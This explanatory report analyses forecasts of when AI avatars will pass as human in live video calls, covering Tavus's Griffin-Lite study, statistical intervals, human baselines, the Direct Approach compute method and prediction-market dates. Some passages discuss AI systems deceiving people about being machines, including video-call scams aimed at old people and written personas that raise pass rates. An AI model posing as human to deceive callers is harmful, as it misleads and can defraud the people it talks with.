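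A more serious problem for forecasters is that GPT-4o bases its scores on transcripts and written descriptions. If a finger melts into a coffee cup and the description leaves it out, the score doesn't change. The benchmark therefore measures whether the system behaved suitably, and a system could score well even if its video looked fake. Real people also scored 3.18 for their nods and expressions, which suggests that the criteria don't quite match what people do, so a system could conceivably score higher than people without being more convincing.

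The caller in VideoFDB is also a recording, so it can't react to what the system says or ask a follow-up question after a mistake. All the clips are in English, and the researchers say their scores depend on how accurate the descriptions are.

NVIDIA scored Griffin-Lite independently, so these figures are better evidence than a company's own ratings. But the benchmark's web page offers the test clips for download and invites developers to submit their models' outputs for scoring. If Tavus submitted outputs this way, it ran the system itself and could have tuned it on the clips first. There is no sign of such tuning, but using a hidden set of clips would rule it out.

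Griffin-Lite's remaining weakness seems to be understanding the caller, where it scores 0.47 points below people, about five times the gap for its own behaviour. Its lead over other systems is also smaller on this measure. The nearest rival scored 3.44, the same as MiniCPM-o with its video switched off. An informed judge would probably do better to test what the avatar notices than to watch how it moves.

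### The one-minute call

Tavus recruited its 54 participants in the United States and Europe, according to ASCII.jp's *AIと1分間ビデオ通話、48％が「人間」と判断* (2026), and told them that their partner was another participant. Xataka reports that they talked for a minute about what they were looking forward to that year. Afterwards they rated the call for qualities such as naturalness, trust and fluency. Tavus waited until after these ratings to ask whether they thought their partner had been a real person, and 26 said yes.

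The usual formula for the margin of error works for that result but not for Tavus's previous system, which fooled one participant in 41. It gives 2.4% plus or minus 4.7 points, so the bottom of the range would be below zero. Wilson's formula avoids this by using the uncertainty at each possible true rate instead of at the measured one:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

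Here *p* is the measured pass rate, *n* is the number of participants, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For one person in 41, *p* is 0.0244, *z*²/2*n* is 0.0468 and the term after the ± sign is 0.0665. The numerator runs from 0.0047 to 0.1377, and dividing by 1.0937 gives an interval from 0.4% to about 13%. For Griffin-Lite, Wilson's formula gives the same interval as the usual formula, 35% to 61%.

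The two intervals are far apart. Even if the old system's true rate was 13% and Griffin-Lite's was 35%, Griffin-Lite would fool almost three times as many people. If the two systems were equally convincing, a difference this large in Griffin-Lite's favour would arise by luck about once in five million such comparisons, so the improvement is almost certainly real, at least under these conditions. But it came with a redesign, so a trend line through the two results would be a poor guide to future progress.

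The intervals account only for chance in who took part. They don't account for Tavus having designed, run and published the study, or for how the participants would have answered after a call with a real person.

### How often would a real person have passed?

None of the accounts of the study includes a human baseline, so the 48% is hard to interpret. Participants expected a person, but some might still have doubted a real one, because asking whether the partner was real can itself cause doubt. If the "more than half" who told Tavus that they had never suspected an AI are a share of all 54 participants, at least 28 people had no suspicion during the call, yet only 26 said the partner was real. In that case, at least two people must have changed their minds when they saw the question.

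The share of participants who detected the avatar, as inferred from its pass rate, depends on how often participants accept real people as human. In a simple model, a share *d* of participants notice something that only an AI would do, and always answer "AI". The rest accept the avatar with probability *h*, as they would a person. The pass rate is then (1 − *d*) × *h*. If *h* is 95%, a pass rate of 48% means that about 49% of participants noticed something. If *h* is 80%, the figure is 40%. Either way, a large minority detected the avatar within a minute, even though they had no reason to look for faults.

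Other tests give a rough idea of *h*. In Li et al.'s speech test, informed listeners accepted 87% of real English speakers. In the public text test from 2023, judges accepted 66% of real people. Those judges had more reason to be suspicious than Tavus's participants, so real people would probably have been accepted more often in the Griffin study. The top of Griffin-Lite's interval, 61%, is below both figures, so Griffin-Lite has probably not reached the milestone by the human-baseline standard, even in this easy test.

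Tavus could easily have measured *h* by pairing some participants with each other, since it had already told them they would talk with another participant. If 54 such calls had produced a human pass rate of 90%, the gap between people and Griffin-Lite would have been 42 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

### How the study measures up

The table sets the study against the eight choices that a question about the milestone has to settle.

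| Choice | The Griffin-Lite study | Likely effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses per judge | One avatar, with no person to compare it with | Raises it |
| What judges know | Tavus told them that their partner was a person | Raises it, probably by the most |
| Effort to expose the AI | None, since nobody knew there was an AI | Raises it |
| Length | One minute | Raises it, by an unknown amount |
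| Medium | Live video in both directions | Lowers it compared with recorded clips |
| Who the judges are | 54 people from the US and Europe | Unclear |
| Pass mark | Tavus counts 48% as a pass | Doesn't affect the rate, only what it means |
| Human baseline | None reported | Doesn't affect the rate, only what it means |

The study meets the hardest technical requirement, because Griffin-Lite had to respond live to people from outside the company. An informed, adversarial test could still give a much lower figure.

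Infobae's *Una IA convenció a la mitad de quienes hablaron con ella* (2026) argues that the study wasn't a Turing test, because it had no judge, and that it was closer to a scam by video call. Infobae also reports that participants who thought their partner was human were 79% confident on average, while those who thought it was an AI were 81% confident. People who had been fooled felt almost as sure as people who hadn't, so asking callers how confident they are would do little to protect them.

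Protos' *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears* reports that X users attached a note to Tavus's announcement pointing out that nobody had independently verified the result and that the test followed no standard protocol. That still appears to be true in late November 2026, since later coverage has repeated Tavus's numbers without adding new trials. Some of it has also changed the description of the test. Mint's *Can you tell if your interviewer is AI?*, which draws on the New York Post, describes the study as a simulated job interview, but in more detailed accounts of the protocol, participants chatted about the year ahead. Anyone who resolves a forecasting question from news reports could therefore record a job interview test that never took place.

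The name "Video Turing Test" can also mislead. Xataka notes that a 2023 paper in AI Magazine used it for a test of whether an AI understands videos as well as a person does. A system could pass that test without generating a human face.

### Telling a puppet from a program

Judges' prior beliefs can also make real people fail. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposed a nonverbal Turing test for robots and on-screen characters. A person interacts with a character for one minute without speaking, then says whether a human is operating it or it is running by itself. An AI passes if most people think a human is operating it.

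Their pilot study used six cartoon-like characters on a large television: a human figure, a penguin, a fish, a robot, a banana and a toilet. Twenty adults spent a minute with each. A hidden operator controlled every character through cameras that tracked the operator's face and upper body. But the researchers told the participants that all the characters were autonomous, and nine of the 20 believed it throughout. Eight suspected a human operator behind at least one character, but no more than four suspected one behind any given character.

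By the test's own rule, human operators failed it. Participants' reasons show how unreliable such judgments can be. Some thought the human figure had an operator because it reacted quickly, while another participant took quick reactions as a sign of a program. One found the reaction times too uniform. Nobody suspected an operator behind the banana or the toilet, perhaps because people expect little of such figures.

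The pilot had no autonomous characters, so it can't show how well an AI would do. Together with the Griffin study, though, it makes a strong case for human baselines. Participants who expected a program often failed to recognize a person, and about half of those who expected a person failed to recognize a program.

The pilot also shows how people test characters when asked to find out what each one can and can't do physically, emotionally and socially. Participants started 1,111 interactions in about 120 minutes, or roughly nine a minute. They raised an arm to see whether the character would copy them, stepped from side to side to see whether its eyes followed, pretended to poke it, and complimented the penguin on its scarf. Some made a series of gestures that together meant "I like you", which a system can interpret only if it remembers the earlier gestures.

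A judge on a video call could do nearly all of this while seated. According to Mint, Tavus has released demonstrations in which Griffin plays Simon Says and helps someone solve a Rubik's Cube, so it can follow some visual requests. But companies choose which demonstrations to publish. An adversarial test would show how well Griffin handles nine unexpected requests a minute.

In *Avatar Arena* (2026), another live test from Tavus, visitors have a call of about 90 seconds with each of two anonymous avatars. Afterwards they say which one they preferred, which felt more like a real human, which was easier to talk to, and which they would want to talk to again. The interface is the same for every company's avatars, which keeps the comparison fair. But like the arenas for video clips, it only ranks avatars against each other, so it would need real people on some of the calls to measure progress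 towards the imitation milestone.

### What the public can use

In late 2026, the systems that people can easily use each lack part of what a video call needs. Google's Gemini Live models and OpenAI's realtime models accept camera video, but they answer with a voice and no face. OpenAI's guide to testing its GPT-Live voice agents also concentrates on audio. It recommends testing first with artificial speech, then with recordings of real people, and finally with a simulated user who holds a longer conversation. These tests help find faults, but they can't show whether a caller would take the agent for a person.

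Video generators have the opposite gap. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can produce realistic people, but only in finished clips. Mediasat notes that in spring 2026 YouTube began letting creators make AI avatars with their own voices for its short videos. These avatars also appear in recordings and don't hold conversations.

Suppliers such as Anam, Keyframe and Tavus sell video avatars that can hold a conversation. Tavus sells its avatars for sales, training and customer service, among other uses. According to company figures reported by Infobae, 150,000 developers and businesses use Tavus's earlier models, which fooled about 2% of participants in its study. So the avatar a customer is likely to meet on a company's website is much easier to recognize as AI than the one in the headline.

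Tavus has given only selected testers access to Griffin-Lite. It says it wants stronger safeguards before a wider release, because the abilities that make a conversation feel natural can also be used to deceive people. On 22 November 2026, Tavus still listed Griffin as a preview. A forecasting question that requires a publicly available system would therefore still be open, even if its writer accepted the October study as a pass.

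Disclosure rules make people less likely to meet an AI that passes as human, even if the technology exists. Xataka reports that since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. That exception covers fewer avatars as they become more convincing. Tavus's own policy also requires clear disclosure, and the informed consent of anyone whose face or voice a customer copies.

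A caller who has seen such a notice can't be fooled the way Tavus's participants were. If the notice appeared on every lawful call in Europe, the public would learn little from those calls about how close the underlying system was to passing, even as it improved. Laboratory tests with informed judges don't have this problem because the judges already know that some witnesses are machines.

A notice won't help someone whose caller is breaking the law. Protos quotes the technology journalist Kevin Roose describing Griffin as a machine for tricking old people into giving away their bank passwords. Whether people meet convincing avatars without warning will depend more on when criminals get a system as good as Griffin-Lite than on Tavus's launch date.

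## Turning measurements into a date

A pass rate shows how well one system did in one test. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to assume how fast the rate will change. They can base that assumption on the trend in earlier pass rates, the time video has taken to catch up with text, or the growth in computing power used to train AI models.

### Fitting a curve to pass rates

A straight line through pass rates eventually goes above 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve. It is easiest to handle in odds. A pass rate *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% has odds of 0.25, or one to four. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year, which makes their logarithm a straight line:

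ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*·*t*

Here *t* is time in years, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how fast the log odds change. When *b* is 0.69, the odds double every year. The forecaster collects results from the same test at several dates, converts them to log odds, fits *a* and *b*, and finds the date when the line reaches the pass mark.

Suppose an independent team ran the draft live video test (400 informed judges, ten-minute calls, a pass mark of 45%) at the end of every year, and the best AI scored 10% in 2026, 17% in 2027 and 31% in 2028. The log odds of these invented scores are −2.20, −1.59 and −0.80, a rise of about 0.70 a year. A straight line fitted to them reaches −0.20, the log odds of the 45% pass mark, in November 2029. Chance variation among 400 verdicts a year could move that date by about six months either way.

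The choice of curve matters more. A straight line through the same pass rates reaches 45% in mid-2030. An S-curve that levels off at 50%, the score a perfect imitation would get, reaches 45% in November 2030. All three curves pass within two and a half percentage points of every result, and the margins of error on the results are three to five points, so the data can't show which curve is right.

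The only measured pass rates for live video are two from Tavus, 1 of 41 for its older system and 26 of 54 for Griffin-Lite. Tavus released Phoenix-4.5, the newest part of the older system, on 10 September 2026 and announced Griffin on 1 October. On a logistic curve fitted to the two results using those dates, the odds of passing rise 37-fold in three weeks. Tavus reported no human baseline, but if real people would pass the test 90% of the time, which is a guess, the curve reaches the human level on 14 October 2026.

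That date passed without any such result. The forecaster could instead date the older system to 6 March 2025, when Tavus launched an earlier cascade with the same three types of model. In its post on Griffin, Tavus says that no previous system had a pass rate above 2%, so the earlier cascade presumably did no better. The forecaster could also replace the measured rates with the less favourable ends of their margins of error, 13% and 35%.

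| Date given to the older system | Human level, from the measured rates | Human level, from 13% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | mid-November 2026 |
| 6 March 2025 | September 2027 | February 2030 |

The same two results therefore give dates more than three years apart. A curve with two unknowns, *a* and *b*, fits any two points exactly, so no data remain to test it. If the pass rate stayed near 2% for 18 months and then jumped to 48% with Tavus's redesign, the size of that one jump is little help in predicting when the next will come. Tavus also decides which results to publish, and it has more reason to publish good ones.

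Results from more companies would help only if they came from the same test, and there is no universally recognized protocol for a video Turing test (El Imparcial, *Una nueva IA consigue engañar a 26 de 54 personas*, 2026).

### What stricter rules do to the date

If the odds of passing double every year, a stricter test that halves them delays the passing date by one year. In Jones and Bergen's text study, LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona passed 65% of the time with Prolific workers and 45% with undergraduates, so its odds were 2.3 times as high with the workers. At one doubling a year, switching only the judges from workers to undergraduates would delay the date by about 14 months.

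Nobody has measured such effects for live video, so the table uses invented values to show how they add up. It starts from Griffin-Lite's 48% in October 2026 and keeps a two-party test with a pass mark of 45%.

| Rules | Assumed cut in the odds | Pass rate in October 2026 | Date of 45% if odds double yearly | Date of 45% if odds quadruple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Tavus ran it | none | 48% | already reached | already reached |
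| Informed judges | to a quarter | 19% | July 2028 | August 2027 |
| Informed judges, ten minutes | to an eighth | 10% | July 2029 | February 2028 |
| Informed, adversarial judges, ten minutes | to a thirty-second | 3% | July 2031 | February 2029 |

A longer call may matter less than assumed in the table, because the people who suspected Tavus's avatar usually did so early, and some text systems have passed at both five and 15 minutes.

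The effect of adversarial judges is the hardest to represent with an adjustment factor, because the pass rate falls sharply whenever judges learn a new trick, and a smooth curve can't follow those drops. A trend in casual tests is therefore weak evidence about when AI will pass an adversarial test.

### Using the lag behind text

AI passed as human in text before it did in any other medium. A forecaster without a usable trend for video can measure how long video took to match an earlier text result, then add that lag to the date when text passed, or is expected to pass, a harder test.

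The length of the lag depends on which results count as comparable.

| Result | Text | Live video | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone announces that an AI has passed | 2014 (Eugene Goostman) | October 2026 (Griffin-Lite) | 12 years |
| About half of people in a two-party test take the AI for human | October 2023 (GPT-4, 49.7%) | October 2026 (Griffin-Lite, 48%) | 3 years |
| Informed judges in a three-party test pick the AI at least half the time | 2025 (GPT-4.5) | no reported case | more than a year so far |

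The three-year lag is the most useful of these, but it is probably too short because GPT-4's judges were informed and Tavus's participants were not. With informed judges, Griffin-Lite would probably have scored lower, and the lag would not yet have ended.

There isn't even one complete measurement of the lag between text and voice. None of the nine speech systems Li et al. tested had passed by September 2025, almost two years after GPT-4's result in text, so the lag with informed listeners was at least that long. Under Tavus's easier conditions, voice had probably caught up by October 2026. Griffin-Lite's participants heard it as well as saw it, and far fewer than 48% would have accepted it if its voice had given it away. Voice therefore seems to have reached that level no later than video, but nobody has published a live voice test that would show how much earlier.

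That leaves one completed lag, between two tests that don't quite match, and one case supports only a wide forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows only that this lag lasted three years, has no prior view of how long lags usually are, and assumes that video is equally likely to catch up in any month, however long it has already taken. Bayes' rule then gives a chance of 3/(3 + *x*) that the next lag lasts more than *x* years. The median is three years, and the 80% interval runs from four months to 27 years.

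No AI has yet passed a long adversarial test in text, so a forecast for video depends on two uncertain quantities, the date an AI passes in text and the lag before one passes in video. If an AI first passes a strict two-hour typed test at the end of 2029, a three-year lag puts the video equivalent at the end of 2032, with an 80% interval from spring 2030 to 2056. Uncertainty about the text date widens that interval further. Most forecasters would narrow it using what they know about AI, but their forecasts would then depend more on that knowledge than on the lag.

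The next lag could well be shorter than the last. A video avatar can speak words generated by the same language models that already do well in typed chats, so a model that passes as human for two hours in text could immediately give an avatar that ability. The lag could also be longer, because a judge on a video call has more ways to detect a machine. The dates are unreliable too, since they depend on when someone ran a test. Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024, but Jones and Bergen's result for it came out in 2025.

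### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the definitions for the Metaculus question, and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to forecast from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both worked at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute a model needs before its text is indistinguishable from human text over a given length.

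Their central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from those of scientists, the model can do what the scientists do, at least in writing. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced the idea to a wider audience, Barnett notes that a model can be better than people and still easy to tell apart from them. The method therefore gives an upper bound on how hard it is to match human ability. It looks at first like a better fit for forecasting the imitation milestone than for the question it was built to answer, because the milestone forecast needs the date of indistinguishability itself.

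**Evidence per token.** A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Let *p* be the probabilities with which people produce the next token and *q* the model's probabilities. An ideal judge knows both exactly. If the model uses "furthermore" four times as often as people do in some context, seeing the word there quadruples the judge's odds that the writer is a machine.

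Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so evidence accumulates token by token. When the judge reads human text, the average evidence per token is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every possible token *x*. *D* is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If the only tokens are "yes" and "no", people use each half the time, and the model outputs "yes" 60% of the time, then *D* is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 nats per token.

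**Length.** The judge begins with even odds, whose logarithm is zero, and after *k* tokens has gathered *k* × *D* nats on average. To be 95% sure, the judge needs odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.944. The number of tokens needed is therefore

*k* = 2.944 / *D*

The judge needs about 294 tokens, roughly a page of text, at 0.01 nats per token, and about 2,944 tokens at 0.001 nats per token. About 144 tokens are enough in the "yes" and "no" example.

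Barnett and Besiroglu's own derivation is slightly more exact. It uses a procedure that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945, in which the judge reads until the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. The judge stops at the wrong verdict about one time in 20, so the average evidence for the truth at the stopping point is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944, or 2.65 nats. This lowers the two lengths to about 265 and 2,650 tokens. With either method, a gap one tenth the size takes ten times as much text to detect.

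They call this length the model's *k*-performance, and the idea extends beyond text. A chess program has a *k*-performance of 250 if a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to tell its play reliably from another grandmaster's. Most games are much shorter than that, so its play would pass as a grandmaster's in almost any single game.

Human judges don't know *p* and *q* exactly, so they take longer than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a slowdown factor, *S*, which makes the length needed *S* times as great. They averaged the guesses of Epoch's staff and put a 70% probability on *S* being between about 10 and 289, with a middle value of about 53.

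**Compute.** Developers train language models to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average number of nats by which each token of human text surprises the model. The loss equals the entropy of human text, meaning the unpredictability that even a perfect model couldn't remove, plus *D*. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the losses of many models:

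Loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*T*^β

*N* is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, *T* is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. As *N* and *T* grow, the loss falls towards *E*. The Direct Approach treats *E* as the entropy of human text, so it estimates *D* as the sum of the other two terms. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *T* operations, so a given amount of compute can go towards a larger model or more data, and the best split gives the lowest *D*.

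Under the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, cutting *D* to a tenth takes about three million times as much compute. Going from 294 tokens of indistinguishable text to 2,944 therefore takes the same increase, unless better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

### From compute to a date

The required length was perhaps the largest uncertainty for Barnett and Besiroglu, whose middle 70% interval ran from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens. According to *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, Epoch's threshold was human-level performance at scientific tasks, and nobody knows how many tokens of convincing scientific writing that requires. For the imitation milestone, the test's rules set the length. If people speak about 200 tokens a minute and the witness talks half the time, the witness produces about 1,000 tokens in a ten-minute call and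 about 12,000 in a two-hour call.

For the words alone in the two-hour call, the target is the training compute at which a judge becomes 95% sure only at the very end. The model's gap can then be at most 2.944 × *S*/12,000 nats per token. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, a training run of about 6 × 10²³ operations, the size of the run for their own model Chinchilla, leaves a gap of about 0.24 nats per token. The law also gives the compute needed for any smaller gap.

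The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, which counts better algorithms as if they were more compute. The last two columns start in 2023 from about 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest known training run when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote.

| Slowdown factor | Gap allowed (nats per token) | Compute (operations) | Date at tenfold growth a year | Date at threefold growth a year |
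|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 5 × 10³⁶ | about 2035 | about 2048 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 1.5 × 10³² | about 2030 | about 2038 |
| 289 | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | about 2025 | about 2028 |

The dates range from 2025 to 2048, although they all rely on the same test and scaling law. Most of the spread comes from the slowdown factor, which began as an average of staff guesses.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes the same step for transformative AI. It concludes that if trends in algorithms and compute continue, they will probably lead within several decades to AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth. Its developers warn that its outputs are not their overall view of when that will happen. Barnett and Besiroglu's first estimate gave some probability to compute levels that AI developers had already reached, so they lowered the probability of those levels and of levels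 slightly above them.

The method has a further problem when applied to a Turing test. A judge who is 95% sure at the end of a call has identified the machine, but to score 45%, the machine has to leave the judge almost guessing. If the evidence comes in many small pieces, a judge who is right 55% of the time has gathered only about 0.03 nats in the whole test, roughly a hundredth of the 2.944 nats needed for 95% confidence. Under the same scaling law, shrinking the gap that much further takes trillions of times as much compute. No developer could supply that, yet GPT-4.5 has already passed a five-minute typed test. So the method's upper bound can be far above what a machine needs to pass.

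### Objections to the method

The GPT-4.5 result also shows a problem with the slowdown factor. Under any slowdown factor, however large, each token would still move the judge towards the truth, so an AI could never score above 50% in a three-party test, but GPT-4.5 scored 73%.

Barnett and Besiroglu also suggest describing imperfect judges as people who notice only a fraction of the evidence, such as a strange hand but not a faulty pixel. They treat this as equivalent to updating too slowly, because a judge who notices a fiftieth of the evidence gathers as much on average as one who updates fifty times too slowly. But when they have to choose, slow updaters lean the right way as often as the ideal judge, though with too little confidence, while judges who miss most of the evidence will often lean the wrong way. In typed chats, the detector GPTZero was far more accurate than people, which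 fits missed evidence better than slow updating.

The 2023 paper proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown but did not run it. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The researchers would compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number the ideal judge needed. The trial would also show whether the slowdown factor is the same for different kinds of text, as the method assumes.

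Other critics doubt that *E* measures the entropy of human text. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, argued that *E* is only the lowest loss that one kind of model, with one kind of training and data, would reach in the limit. If so, a model could reach *E* and still differ from people, and the method would underestimate the compute needed. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law's form and constants may be wrong and that it strictly applies only to the model and data used to fit it. They reply that similar laws have held across many model sizes and kinds of data.

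A more practical objection is that the scaling law doesn't account for what happens after this first stage of training. Developers then train the model to be helpful, polite and open about being an AI, all of which makes it easier to recognize. A tester can undo part of that with a written persona, which doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate without any extra training compute. Since late 2024, developers have also put growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason longer before they answer.

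Barnett answers this kind of objection by saying that the method gives an upper bound and doesn't predict how developers will train their models. That is a fair defence for transformative AI, where any easier route only brings the date forward. It is weaker for the imitation milestone, because post-training can make a model's output less like human text as well as more like it, and a model with a low loss can still fail if the developer's product discloses that it is an AI.

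The last objection is that text from the internet is a poor stand-in for a live conversation. *D* is an average over ordinary text, but a judge who chooses the questions will look for topics where the model is least like a person. The gap that matters in an adversarial test is therefore larger than the average gap, by an amount nobody has measured. Barnett and Besiroglu partly answer this by saying the method works for any task on which a model predicts one step after another. They suggest checking it on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing the compute it predicts with the compute researchers actually needed. A scaling law fitted to adversarial conversations would match the milestone better, but fitting one would require a large set of such conversations.

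### What audio and video would require

To use the Direct Approach for a video call, researchers would first need a loss that measures the gap between generated and real video. Many video generators use diffusion, which doesn't assign a probability to each successive piece of a clip, so its training loss isn't *D* plus a constant. Models that generate sound or video one token at a time would fit the method better. Barnett and Besiroglu cite work from 2020 that found scaling laws of the same general form for media other than text.

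The ideal judge would then be almost useless for forecasting video. The compressed form of a five-second LTX-Video clip has about 737,000 numbers, or about 8.8 million for a minute. If each number gave the ideal judge only a millionth of a nat of evidence, the odds after one minute would be nearly 7,000 to one. People miss nearly all of that evidence, so the slowdown factor for video would have to be very large, and the forecast would depend on it almost entirely.

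Measuring what people notice each second would be more useful. In a live version of the proposed experiment, judges would talk to a person or an AI and press a key when they were 95% sure which it was. If they typically needed a minute, they would be getting about 0.05 nats of evidence a second, and an AI would need to cut that to about 0.005 for judges to need ten minutes. Software could make the experiment cheaper, but only if it detected the same things people notice.

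Researchers would then have to repeat the measurement on several models that share a design and differ only in training compute, to see how fast the evidence per second falls as compute grows. Tavus and its competitors would have to provide these models, and they have little reason to build weaker versions of a product for this. Without these models, nobody knows whether cutting the evidence to a tenth would take three million times as much compute, as in text, or only ten times as much.

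Even a good scaling law would not account for how fast a model must run during a live call. A larger model usually takes longer to produce each piece of video, so a developer could train a more convincing model that runs too slowly to use. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that the supply of useful compute is the most important factor in AI progress. Live video gives some reason to doubt this, at least over short periods, because Tavus attributes Griffin's gain over its cascade to a new design.

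## Reading expert and crowd forecasts

A forecaster who distrusts every trend line can start from other people's forecasts. Most public forecasts closely related to the imitation milestone are about typed conversation, and their dates differ by as much as 17 years. The table lists the main ones from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, along with one from a survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

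| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters | What the test involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030? (Metaculus) | 85% | October 2025 | 525 | Two-hour typed interviews, three judges |
| The same bet (Manifold) | 58% | April 2025 | – | The same |
| First pass in a long, informed, adversarial Turing test (Metaculus) | median 10 May 2029 | October 2025 | 175 | At least two hours, experts as judges |
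| "High quality" Turing test (Manifold) | expected year 2046 | May 2026 | about 1,100 traders | Draft rules only |
| A song that nobody can tell from a popular musician's (survey) | at least 50% by 2028 | October 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | A finished recording |

All of these figures are at least six months old, and opinion has moved since. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a report based on 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that development there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi describes how prominent forecasters then moved their dates for powerful AI earlier, and he thinks many of those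 revisions were overdue. The revisions concerned capability, so they don't apply directly to passing as human. But a crowd asked today about a two-hour typed test would probably give a somewhat earlier date than it did in October 2025.

### Two Metaculus questions that don't quite agree

The median Metaculus date for the long adversarial test moved from July 2028, when Manifold opened its own market on the subject (in 2024 or before), to May 2029 in October 2025. Over the same period, the estimated chance of an AI passing the Kurzweil–Kapor test fell from about 88% to 85%. Jones and Bergen published their 73% result for GPT-4.5 during that time, so five-minute chats with members of the public evidently didn't persuade these forecasters that AI was close to passing a two-hour test with experts.

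Metaculus shows a range next to the median, and for the long test it ran from 9 November 2026 to October 2033. This range normally covers the middle half of the community's probability, so the crowd gave a 25% chance of a pass before 9 November 2026. That date has gone by with no reported pass, so a reader in late November 2026 can update the forecast by removing that 25% and dividing the remaining probability by 0.75. The chance of a pass by May 2029, the original median, falls from 50% to 33% (25/75), and the chance by October 2033 falls from 75% to 67% (50/75). A logistic curve through those two points puts the new median in July 2031.

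This correction moves the median by more than two years. It is the right correction for estimating when the question will resolve, even if the only reason for the delay is that nobody has held the test. It is less informative about what AI could do in the test, and forecasters may have learned other things since October 2025 that point to an earlier date.

The two Metaculus forecasts also seem inconsistent. The uncorrected curve for the long test gives about a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, against 85% for the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Both tests involve two-hour interviews. Barnett's rules for the long test require expert judges, which makes it harder, but its pass mark is more lenient. The bet has an organizer and a deadline, whereas nobody has committed to running the other test, and that could justify part of the 31-point gap. The rest may be because different people forecast the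 two questions, with three times as many forecasting the bet.

Some of the difference could also come from outdated forecasts, since neither platform requires people to update theirs. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a range for another question, when an AI would pass what the site calls the "laugh test". The range began in December 2024. Unless forecasters expected the site to settle the question with a past date, part of that range was left over from earlier guesses.

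Manifold put the Kurzweil–Kapor bet at 58% in April 2025, and Metaculus put it at 85% six months later. Manifold traders thought Kurzweil might lose under a strict reading of the rules, however clever AI became, because developers train it to be honest. They also wondered whether one side would concede without a test. Both are doubts about whether the event will happen, and a forecast of 85% leaves only 15% for all such doubts combined.

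### Manifold's jump to 2046

Manifold's market on a "high quality" Turing test shows one headline number, the expected year. Saved copies of the page give very different values, and the dates on the copies aren't always reliable. One bears a date in December 2025, but in its comments traders are still waiting for GPT-5, which puts it in late 2024. The total amount traded is a better guide to the order, because it can only go up. (Ṁ is the site's play money.)

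| Copy | Total traded | Expected year |
|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2024 | Ṁ650,000 | 2032 |
| 8 April 2025 | Ṁ970,000 | 2031 |
| 18 May 2025 | Ṁ980,000 | 2034 |
| 7 March 2026 (two copies) | Ṁ1.1 million | 2036 and 2038 |
| 9 May 2026 | Ṁ1.1 million | 2046 |

The movement could come from news about AI, a small number of trades, or the way the site calculates an expected year.

News explains very little of the change in these forecasts. Jones and Bergen's result, the most relevant event in the spring of 2025, should have brought the date forward, but the expected year moved from 2031 to 2034. News in early 2026 also favoured earlier dates. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of their own predictions, says that by early March the author's January forecast for AI on software tasks already looked too cautious. A trader on the March copy of the Manifold page gave a reasonable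 argument for later dates. They had just sold their shares because the market depends on someone running the test and someone building a leading model that pretends to be human, which developers train their models not to do. But a commenter on the late 2024 copy had made much the same point, so it can't account for a jump of eight or ten years in two months.

The calculation exaggerates the movement but doesn't cause it. One trader explained on Manifold that the headline is the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, which makes it an average, not a median. In 2025 another trader noticed that the years 2025 to 2029 had a combined probability of 62% while the headline was 2031. Those figures are compatible if the remaining 38% was spread over later years averaging about 2037, but the median was 2029 or earlier.

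The last option, 2049, also covers every later year and "never." Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 adds two years to the average (0.10 × 20) but may hardly change the median.

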